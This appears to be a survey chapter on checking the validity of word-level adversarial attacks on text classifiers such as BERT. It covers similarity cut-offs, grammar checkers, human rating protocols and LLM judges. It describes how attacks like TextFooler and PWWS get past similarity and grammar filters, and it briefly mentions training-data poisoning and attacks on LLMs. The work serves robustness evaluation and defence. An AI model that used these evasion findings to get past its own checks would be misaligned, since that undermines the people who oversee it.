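Because BERTScore averages over tokens, a small edit barely lowers the score even when it changes the meaning. If 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the last pair has a similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.98, whether that pair is a loose synonym or an antonym. In practice, the neighbouring tokens' vectors also shift a little. *Breaking the Reviewer* reports BERTScores above 0.98 for TextFooler and BERT-Attack and treats them as evidence that the edits preserve meaning. This evidence is weak, because attacks that leave most words alone will score high whether or not they preserve meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that swapping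 an adjective for its antonym could pass a BERTScore check, and concludes that neither BERTScore nor USE similarity reflects the quality of adversarial examples well.

A medical benchmark shows the same weakness outside adversarial attacks. In *MedMeta* (2026), language models wrote conclusions from sets of medical studies, once from the correct studies and once from versions with negated findings. BERTScore compared each conclusion with a reference text. For four of the six models, the conclusions from negated findings scored slightly higher on average, and the two averages differed by no more than 0.01 for any model.

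It is unclear whether BERTScore or USE makes the better filter. Morris ran two attacks at a range of similarity cut-offs. One replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier, and the other replaced at least three words with antonyms to fool the similarity check. A good check lets the synonym attack succeed often before it admits antonyms. Morris scored this from 0 to 1, and USE beat BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, though sometimes narrowly (0.383 to 0.382 in the closest case). But BERTScore was better at recognising paraphrases in two datasets of closely worded pairs. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better when one or two words change and USE is better when more do.

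Morris also found examples more than twice as often with the synonym attack as with the antonym attack. This might suggest that most reported errors are real if WordNet synonyms preserved meaning, but Chiang and Lee later found that many do not.

### Grammar checkers and acceptability classifiers

A grammar filter usually compares error counts:

added grammar errors = errors in the altered text − errors in the original

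Subtracting the original text's errors avoids penalising an attack for mistakes the original writer made. The usual tool is LanguageTool, a free proofreading program. It combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences, and uses perplexity to spot commonly confused words. Morris and colleagues ran it on examples from TextFooler and the genetic attack. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. For example, a plural after "a", as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

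However, LanguageTool misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had flagged no errors and put verbs into the wrong form. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item. It flagged no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". Some research datasets are also hard for a rule-based checker to parse. Morris and colleagues note this problem with their short film reviews, which were already in lower case and split into tokens. A filter could restore capitals and normal spacing before running the checker, and it should do the same to the original text so that the two error counts remain comparable.

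An acceptability classifier is a model trained to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. It scores the whole sentence, so it may detect oddities that no one has written a rule for. Morris and colleagues suggest this approach for detecting suspicious text and cite Warstadt and colleagues (2018), who trained sentence encoders to tell real sentences from fake ones. They also mention Grover, a text generator that could identify its own news articles with high accuracy, though it may be less accurate on text from other programs. An acceptability score also cannot establish that an example is valid, since "The service was great" is acceptable English. And because the classifier is a trained model, an attack that searches against it may find sentences that it wrongly accepts, as Morris did with USE.

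### Setting cut-offs from human ratings

The choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of attack. Chiang and Lee list well-known attacks with sentence-similarity cut-offs ranging from 0.7 to 0.98. TextAttack's developers recommend basing cut-offs on human evaluation, and Morris and colleagues show how to do this.

Morris and colleagues first measured how well two existing attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack, preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28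 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the standard of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share many words, even if the meanings differ. Wording the question this way can therefore lead human raters to make the same mistake as the encoders.

The team then chose two cut-offs for a stricter version of TextFooler:

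1. For single words, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the word vectors and chose a minimum of 0.9.
2. For whole passages, they kept the word limit at 0.9 and generated examples with minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. People rated 100 examples at each level. The team chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same.

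The 0.98 limit applies to a BERT encoder fine-tuned to judge similarity. Chiang and Lee mistakenly list it as a limit on USE, which would matter to anyone who copied the number into a filter.

The stricter version also used LanguageTool to reject candidates with new grammar errors. Its examples averaged 4.06 for preserving meaning on long film reviews (IMDB), 3.94 on Yelp reviews and 4.18 on short film reviews, though individual examples could still have changed meaning. People could tell real from altered short film reviews 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

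The success rate fell sharply. The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT classifiers that succeeded, including in tests with one limit removed at a time. SNLI and MNLI are natural language inference datasets.

| Limits on the attack | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All the stricter limits | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
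| Without the word limit | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Without the sentence limit | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

The word limit accounted for most of the effect. The grammar check made little difference, either because the other limits had already excluded most ungrammatical candidates or because LanguageTool missed many of those that remained.

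All of these limits applied during the search, so when one rejected a candidate, the attack could try another. Once the attack has finished, it can no longer do this. The drop is therefore not the effect of a post-generation filter, and the 10.6% for short film reviews does not show how many of TextFooler's original successes would pass the same checks.

The experiment also corrected an earlier comparison between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but the genetic attack had a stricter rule for substitute words. TextFooler accepted words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack limited the squared distance between word vectors to 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the genetic attack required a similarity of at least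 0.75.

Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits on short film reviews. The genetic search had the higher success rate each time, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser limits. Under the stricter limits, though, TextFooler needed only about 27 queries to the victim model per attack, while the genetic search needed about 4,432.

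### What gets past the usual checks

Chiang and Lee examined the substitutions themselves, starting with PWWS. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, draws on all the senses at once. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would be a valid replacement for "recommend", but "urge" would not, because it belongs to a different sense.

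The researchers used software to identify the sense of each original word and then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Of 26,600 replacements in news items, 20.2% passed this test. (An appendix to the paper gives 16.2%.) Another 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense, and about 4% were other forms of the same word. In one item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a reference to a scientist analysing a politician's blood.

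TextFooler did much worse by this standard. Only about 4% of its replacements were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and 91% were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word. But no one rated these replacements by hand, and WordNet does not list every acceptable substitute. In the stricter version of TextFooler, only 14% of replacements were WordNet synonyms, yet people on average agreed or very nearly agreed that its examples preserved the meaning. The two results come from different datasets, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a filter based on WordNet would reject many harmless changes.

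Chiang and Lee then tested whether the usual similarity checks could separate synonyms that match the original word's sense from other words. They scored the word-vector check on a measure where a perfect check gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

| Type of word to reject | Score of the word-vector check |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random uncommon word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
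| Synonym in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

The high score for antonyms comes from TextFooler's adjusted vectors, although the "imaginable" review shows exceptions remain. The score below 0.5 means forms such as "recommends" tend to be closer to "recommend" than its synonyms are. Raising the cut-off therefore favours changes of word form, many of them ungrammatical.

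Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per news item, using a different type of replacement each time. USE did not separate even the antonyms, which lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Replacing words with random common ones still left an average similarity of roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks use a cut-off of about 0.85 or lower. Two small encoders fine-tuned on a similarity benchmark did better with antonyms, but the one that Chiang and Lee examined most closely still handled synonyms in the wrong sense poorly. A much stronger general-purpose encoder did no better than USE.

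These weaknesses can reinforce each other. In the stricter version of TextFooler, high similarity limits favour changes of word form, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. Chiang and Lee found that 43% of the attack's replacements against BERT changed the word's form, such as "world oil market" becoming "world oil marketed". Morris and colleagues' report that none of the attack's examples added grammar errors therefore means only that LanguageTool found none.

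Chiang and Lee advise researchers to test their checks on the kind of strange text that attacks produce. To test a similarity filter, researchers could make two sets of edits to some original texts, one that preserves the label and one that reverses it, and measure how often the filter accepts each. If it accepts both sets equally often, no cut-off on that score will separate them.

### Whether a cut-off carries over

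A cut-off that works on one dataset may fail on another. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if USE similarity was at least 0.95. They had two people judge whether each of 100 altered texts per attack still belonged to its original class, scoring 1 for yes, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for no. TextFooler's altered film reviews averaged 0.92, but its altered hate-speech tweets averaged 0.46, even though their average similarity was 0.97. Raters still gave the tweets 3.76 out of 5 for similarity of meaning. An edit can apparently leave most of a message intact while removing what made it hateful, which makes a general similarity score a poor filter for this task. Xu and colleagues suspect that the noisy language of Twitter also disrupts the automatic measures.

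Recent comparisons with human judgement also cast doubt on automatic similarity scores. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) concerns texts that an attacker slips into a model's training data, not adversarial examples, but it uses the same measures. Seven people rated how well altered film reviews preserved the original meaning. Reviews from one paraphrasing method averaged 2.10 out of 5, and most no longer had the right sentiment, yet their automatic similarity was 0.690. Reviews from another method averaged 4.28 and all kept the right sentiment, but their automatic similarity was slightly lower, at 0.669. The paper calls its similarity measure USE but, according to a footnote, it used a different encoder.

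Automatic measures of writing quality can also differ from human ratings. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a model learned to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would handle them badly. The rewritten sentences scored as well as the originals, or slightly better, on automatic measures of grammar and naturalness. Human raters found them slightly less grammatical and moderately less natural. The paper suggests that people notice nested clauses and unusual phrasing that the automatic scores don't reflect.

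Combining rules does not guarantee a better filter. Frias fitted a check that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on the texts used to fit it, but only 53% on texts written separately. A model trained for natural language inference also did well on the first set and barely better than chance on the second. Anyone who sets a cut-off from human ratings should therefore test the filter on rated examples not used to set it, preferably from a different dataset or attack, before relying on it.

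Even an imperfect rule can save work when a better check is resource-intensive. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* uses cosine similarity to narrow down thousands of candidates during the search, and an LLM judge to make the final decision about meaning.

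## Filtering by hand

Researchers who set cut-offs from human ratings already need people to judge some examples. They can also have people judge every example and filter by the answers. The result depends heavily on the question they ask the judges.

### Choosing the question

Judges can label the altered text, which tests validity, or say whether a computer altered it, which tests naturalness. They can also say whether it means the same as the original, which is a stricter test than labeling.

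*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes a review that called a film one of the dullest its writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Judges still rated the review as very negative, presumably because of the rest of the text, so it would pass a label filter. But a judge who compared the two versions of that sentence would probably say that the meaning had changed.

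Results for TextFooler vary just as widely. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave 85.9% of its examples the original label but suspected a computer of altering 61.5% of them. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked about meaning instead, and only 24% of TextFooler's word changes scored above 5 on a seven-point scale of agreement. The studies also used different texts and victim models, so the choice of question does not explain the whole gap between their results. These results nevertheless suggest that a label filter would keep much more of TextFooler's output than a meaning filter.

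### Why similarity ratings mislead

In many attack papers, human judges rate how similar the altered text is to the original. Jin and colleagues had judges label each TextFooler example as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original. The averages were 0.91 for short film reviews and 0.86 for natural language inference, which they took as evidence that people see little difference. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's examples averaged only 3.28 out of 5.

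Hauser and colleagues suggest that people comparing two long documents ignore the details, so a few changed words hardly affect their answer. They recommend showing judges the passages that changed.

Similarity ratings also need a reference point. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, included pairs of identical texts in their survey, which should have scored 5 out of 5. News items, which averaged 43 words, scored 4.96, but film reviews, which averaged 258 words, scored only 4.13. The altered texts scored about the same in both datasets, at 3.29 for news and 3.40 for reviews, but this was 1.67 points below the identical pairs for news and only 0.73 below for reviews. The larger drop for news makes sense, because the attack had changed about 15% of the words in the news items and 3% in the reviews.

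### Rating one word change at a time

Hauser and colleagues had people judge one word change at a time to avoid long comparisons. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for news and Yelp reviews. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 changes shown as word pairs without context and another 100 shown with a short piece of the surrounding text. They rated whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

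| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Scored above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's score fell the most when raters saw the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that it often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE scored lowest even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity limit of the four.

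Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole examples preserve meaning, counting an example only if every change in it is acceptable. If a share q of an attack's changes is acceptable and the changes are independent, an example with i changes passes with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the probability is 24% for one change, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of changes each attack made, this gives about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore conclude that 96% to 99% of the examples are invalid.

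The changes are not really independent. If acceptable changes cluster in the same texts, more examples will pass than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues expect fewer to pass, partly because a reader who accepts each change separately may still reject a text that contains several. Their figure concerns whether a text keeps its meaning, not whether it keeps its label. The "neatest" review would be invalid by their standard, although its label stayed the same.

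The study also supports using people instead of a strict automatic cut-off. Raters accepted more changes as the word and sentence similarity scores rose, but they also accepted some that Morris and colleagues' limits of 0.90 and 0.98 would reject.

### A judging procedure

These studies suggest the following steps:

1. **Choose the question.** To ask about the label, show the altered text alone, since the original could influence the answer. To ask about meaning, show both versions and highlight the changes.
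2. **Recruit and train judges.** Let them practise on texts with known answers. Hauser and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate above 98%. Tonni and colleagues added three attention checks to every batch of 50 sentences. Native speakers are not always the most suspicious readers: in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, they suspected 57.0% of altered texts, while people with professional-level English suspected 64.6%.
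3. **Hide the source.** Judges should not know which attack produced a text or see two versions of the same one. Mozes and colleagues used separate groups to rate sentiment and naturalness, which prevents one answer from influencing the other.
4. **Mix in unaltered texts.** Match them to the altered texts in length and subject, and shuffle the order.
5. **Set the vote needed.** Do this before seeing the answers, so that the result can't influence the rule.
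6. **Report agreement.** Include the number of judges per text and how often they gave the same answer.

Tonni and colleagues paid US$0.13 per judgement. At that rate, five judgements each for 1,000 adversarial examples and 1,000 unaltered texts would cost $1,300, before any platform fees.

### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues conducted a much larger survey than most earlier studies. They ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and Yelp reviews and selected over 3,000 altered and unaltered texts, each with at most 50 words. Of the 378 participants, 200 came from the survey platform Prolific and the rest from places such as LinkedIn and university networks. The questionnaire had three parts:

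- Participants read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they selected the words they thought it had changed.
- They read four more altered texts, this time knowing how many words had changed, and selected that many.
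- They compared those four texts with the originals and judged whether the changes had introduced grammar errors or altered the meaning.

Participants put 28.14% of the adversarial examples in a different class from the original and suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of them. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of the changed words. The first two percentages varied widely by attack.

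| Texts | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All adversarial examples | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

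The 52.38% is less impressive given that people would have found about a quarter of the changed words by choosing at random, since the attacks had changed roughly a quarter of all words on average.

Participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the 28.14% doesn't directly measure the share of invalid examples. Assuming participants judged valid adversarial examples as accurately as unaltered texts, the invalid share would be about 22% if every invalid example had clearly reversed its sentiment, and about 44% if every one had become so ambiguous that people guessed. Each altered text had only about one reader on average, so the survey can't distinguish between these cases. The survey can be used to compare attacks, but filtering requires a decision on each example and therefore several judges per example.

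Participants were most suspicious of unclear texts. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial examples whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear", which is close to the 21.43% for unaltered texts.

The effect of grammar is harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors did not make people more suspicious, and *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post about the survey, repeats that minor errors mattered less than clarity. But participants had to say whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant correct grammar. If "yes" means the same in the published table, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, which would reverse the conclusion.

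The researchers also reviewed 16 earlier papers. By their count, three used no human judges, two did not say how many they used, and nine used between two and ten. The genetic attack used 20 and TextBugger used 297, but TextBugger's judges assessed naturalness only for single words. With two or three judges, one unusually lenient or suspicious person can shift the result.

The survey covers attacks published up to 2021. The blog post warns that text from newer language models may arouse much less suspicion.

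### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues collected ratings of about 3,000 sentences from film reviews, including versions altered by four attacks. The scale ran from 1, very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05, those altered by the genetic attack 2.23, by TextFooler 2.24, by a character-level attack 2.55 and by BAE 2.68. All of these averages are below the midpoint of 3, on the human side of the scale.

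To use these ratings as a filter, researchers have to decide which scores count as suspicious.

| Scores that count as suspicious | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 17% | 27% |
| 2 to 5 | 61% | 71% |

The wider range rejects far more altered texts but doesn't separate them any better from unaltered ones, since the gap is ten percentage points with either range. Tonni and colleagues note that it brings their results closer to the 60.33% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But the two studies still disagree on unaltered texts, since the wider range flags 61% of them, compared with 21.43% in the earlier survey. BAE also aroused more suspicion than TextFooler in one study and less in the other, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why.

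Instructions can also affect the ratings. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told annotators that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The average rating for altered sentences rose from 2.42 in the main survey to 2.64, but the average for unaltered sentences rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42. The order of the attacks stayed the same, so the change matters little for ranking them. But a filter with a fixed cut-off would reject more texts, both altered and unaltered.

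Automatic scores are a poor substitute for asking people how suspicious a text looks. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, compared the suspicion ratings with 11 automatic measures of text similarity. The strongest correlation was −0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

### Comparing machine edits with human edits

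Adversarial examples can seem worse than ordinary prose partly because replacing single words is an awkward way to rewrite a text. Mozes and colleagues tested how well people do under the same restriction by having 43 crowdworkers try to fool a sentiment classifier on 170 film reviews. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and keep the grammar correct. The interface highlighted influential words and showed the classifier's response after each attempt.

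The workers succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews. In a practice task without the rules on meaning and grammar, they had succeeded on 86%. A separate group then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness, with an average of 3.55 judges per text.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept their sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% |
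| BAE | 43.0% | 82% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% |

The second column of percentages leaves out texts with an average rating exactly at the midpoint. Among the successes that kept their sentiment, the human edits did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any attack. But people needed far fewer attempts, averaging 10.9 queries to the classifier compared with 515 for TextFooler.

A filter that accepts only perfect prose would therefore also reject many human edits. This is a reason to compare machine edits with both unaltered texts and, where possible, human edits made under the same restrictions. The validity check still applies to both kinds of edit. The workers were not professional writers, and people who could rephrase whole sentences might do much better.

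### Measuring agreement

Judges sometimes agree by chance, especially if most of them give the same answer to nearly every text. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic for three or more judges, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over all texts. Pₑ is the agreement that random answers would produce if each answer were as common as it is in the data. It equals the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 texts with three judges each.

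| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges choose "valid" | 80 | 90 |
| Two choose "valid", one "invalid" | 10 | 10 |
| All three choose "invalid" | 10 | 0 |
| P | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Pₑ | 76.9% | 93.6% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | −0.03 |

The judges agree equally often in both sets, but kappa is much lower in Set B because almost every answer is "valid". A low kappa can therefore mean that there were few invalid examples to agree on. Researchers should report P and the share of each answer alongside kappa.

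In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six language models rewrite 16,000 human texts in ways meant to fool detectors of AI writing. Three people checked 300 pairs of originals and rewrites by hand, and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and on topic. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71, which is fairly consistent, but judges who agree can still be wrong. A rewrite can also stay on topic while changing the meaning of the original.

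An audit like this estimates the quality of a dataset but does not filter it. If 8% of the 16,000 rewrites are bad, about 1,280 bad rewrites remain in the dataset. The sample is also small for judging each of the 36 rewriting methods separately. If the auditors spread it evenly, they checked about eight texts per method, and a method that fails 20% of the time has a 17% chance of showing no failures in eight texts.

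Fleiss' kappa is less suitable for rating scales, because it treats scores of 1 and 2 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5. Tonni and colleagues instead measured the average distance of each sentence's three scores from their median. The result was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.33. Random answers with the same overall mix of scores would give about 0.70, so the annotators agreed only slightly more than by chance. For 23 of the 315 sentences, one annotator was very confident that a person had written the text and another was very confident that a computer had altered it. A filter that relied on one such rating per example would be largely arbitrary.

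### The cost of a strict vote

Collecting several votes per text reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but a strict rule can reject many valid examples. Suppose five people judge each text, as they did for *Adversarial GLUE*, and a filter keeps an example only if at least four of them choose the original label. If each judge is right 85.8% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that a valid example passes is:

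5 × 0.858⁴ × 0.142 + 0.858⁵ = 0.850

The first term covers exactly four correct votes and the second covers five, so the filter rejects about 15% of valid examples. The next table compares this rule with a simple majority and a unanimous vote in a task with two labels. It assumes judges are equally accurate on examples whose label has clearly reversed and guess on ambiguous ones.

| Votes needed | Valid examples rejected | Reversed examples kept | Ambiguous examples kept |
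|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 15.0% | 0.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 53.5% | under 0.01% | 3.1% |

A majority vote already catches almost all reversed examples, so requiring a fourth vote mainly helps by removing more ambiguous texts. The stricter rule makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but losing 15% of the valid attacks may be too much for a security test.

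In practice, judges often make mistakes on the same texts. If all five always made the same mistakes, each rule in the table would reject 14.2% of valid examples, and a majority vote would be no better than a single judge. Meng and Wattenhofer took a majority vote of five people on unaltered film reviews, and it matched the dataset's label only 92% of the time. A majority vote of five independent judges who were each 85.8% accurate would have reached 97.7%. Shared mistakes could explain the difference, but so could less accurate judges or wrong labels in the dataset.

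### Unaltered texts as a control

Researchers should also pass unaltered texts through the filter, with the same judges, question and voting rule. The best controls are the originals of the adversarial examples, as long as no judge sees both versions. If the judges also reject an original, the attack may not be why they rejected its altered version.

The control gives only a rough estimate of false rejections among adversarial examples. The true rate may be higher, because odd wording can make a valid example harder to label than its original. The comparison can still change how we interpret a result. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a filter with one judge per text would have rejected 14.1% of TextFooler's examples for having the wrong label, but also 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. The difference was not statistically significant.

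## Filtering with a language model

Paying several people to judge every example soon becomes expensive, so researchers increasingly put the same questions to a language model, called an LLM judge. Chiang and Lee (2023) were among the first to test this, in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* They paid US$140 for an English teacher to rate 200 short stories, while a language model did the same job for less than $5. The human ratings took over a week, including recruitment, and the model's took a few hours.

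An LLM judge processes each word in context, so it can detect reversals of meaning that a similarity score misses. But it may also make the same mistakes as the victim model, or rate the odd text that attacks produce too highly.

### Setting up the judge

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, describe a typical set-up. Their prompt gives GPT-4:

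- the original and altered texts, with the changed words marked
- a scoring guide that runs from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning)
- a worked example, in which "little enthusiasm" becomes "much enthusiasm" and scores 1
- an instruction to write an analysis of at most 50 words and then a score.

The researcher chooses a cut-off, and the filter discards every example that scores below it. These examples come from the data that GPT-4 scored.

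| Score | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "achieves its main strategic objective" | "perceives its cardinal political objective" |
| 2 | "full of sharp, smart satire" | "full of sharp, impertinent irony" |
| 3 | "smart and fun, but far more witty than it is wise" | "smart and funny, but not more funny than it is wise" |
| 4 | "a solid job" | "a solid labor" |
| 5 | "true star" | "unfeigned star" |

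The guide defines only 1 and 5, which leaves the meaning of a 3 to the judge. The example that scored 3 omits the claim that the film is wittier than it is wise, but the review is probably still favourable. A cut-off of 3 would keep this example, while the cut-off of 4 that Morris and colleagues set for average human ratings would reject it. Describing every score in words would make the choice of cut-off less arbitrary.

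The cut-off also has to apply to each example, because averages can hide bad ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well their rewrites preserved meaning, and the ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. A set of rewrites could average 4.5 with one in eight scoring 1 and the rest scoring 5.

"Unfeigned star" preserves the original meaning, but few reviewers would write it, so a filter needs a separate question about naturalness. *LBA* used GPT-4o to check meaning and fluency separately. In four tests, examples from HQA-Attack, an earlier attack, passed the meaning check 62% to 93% of the time but the fluency check only 13% to 50%.

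Some judges give a verdict instead of a score. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* uses one to decide whether a reworded question is equivalent to the original. Each question must imply the other, and both must have the same correct answer. A verdict needs no cut-off, but researchers can't adjust how strict the filter is without rewriting the prompt.

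The order of the reason and the verdict also matters. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. GPT-4 wrote its analysis before its score, whereas the judge of reworded questions gives its verdict before its explanation.

### Training a smaller judge

Calling GPT-4 for every candidate in a large attack would be slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, AVLLM, to imitate its scores:

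1. They took 15,300 texts from five datasets of news, film reviews and Yelp reviews, and attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS. This produced about 13,800 successful adversarial examples.
2. GPT-4 scored each example from 1 to 5 and explained the score.
3. The researchers trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 of these examples and kept the other 1,700 or so for validation.

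Without this training, TinyLlama could barely follow the instructions.

Short film reviews make up 79% of the examples, and only 198 are long reviews from IMDB. The researchers sampled fewer long texts because those take longer to attack and score. AVLLM was therefore trained on few long documents, in which a judge has more text to weigh against each change.

AVLLM's scores can also vary between runs, because Zhou and colleagues sample its output with a high degree of randomness. They report that this setting brings judges' scores closer to human ratings. But an example could score 3 in one run and 2 in the next, which would change the decision at a cut-off of 3. Scoring each example several times and taking the median would reduce this variation.

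### Why agreement within one point says little

Five of the paper's authors rated examples using the same prompt as GPT-4. AVLLM matched their scores exactly 86% of the time and GPT-4 72% of the time, and both came within one point 99% of the time. Surprisingly, AVLLM did better than GPT-4, the model that trained it. A test with outside raters would show whether the result holds.

The 99% figure is weak evidence that AVLLM makes a good filter. Suppose people give half of the examples a 2 and the other half a 3, and AVLLM gives each example the other score. Every score is within one point of the human score, but a filter with a cut-off of 3 would disagree with people about whether to keep every single example.

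Many real examples score just below the cut-off. On SST-2, another set of short film reviews, TextFooler had a raw success rate of 99.5% against BERT. Filtering with AVLLM reduced this to 51.6% at a cut-off of 2 and 17.2% at a cut-off of 3. So about 48% of the successful examples scored 1, 35% scored 2 and 17% scored 3 or more. A judge that gave every example a 2, regardless of quality, would be within one point of AVLLM on at least 83% of them, but would reject them all at a cut-off of 3.

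Exact agreement is more informative. If AVLLM and people give the same score to 86% of examples, their decisions to keep or reject can differ on at most 14%, wherever the cut-off is. But even that can be a large error when few examples are valid. If 17 of 100 examples should pass, 14 wrong decisions could result in anywhere from 3 to 31 passing. Researchers should report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects examples at the cut-off they use.

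### How many successes survive

In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues compared raw attack success rates with the rates after people or GPT-4 removed examples whose meaning had changed.

| Attack | Raw success | BERTScore | After human filtering | After GPT-4 filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 95.1 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 96.0 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 95.3 | 28.8% | 35.3% |
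| PWWS | 87.6% | 94.7 | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 95.7 | 45.2% | 39.7% |

BERTScore did not reflect these losses. It was slightly higher for BAE than for PWWS, although BAE had less than half as many successes after human filtering.

Attack success rates after filtering by GPT-4 are fairly close to those after filtering by people, differing by at most 6.5 percentage points. This suggests that GPT-4 can reasonably estimate how much an attack's success rate depends on changes in meaning, although similar rates don't prove that GPT-4 and people kept the same examples.

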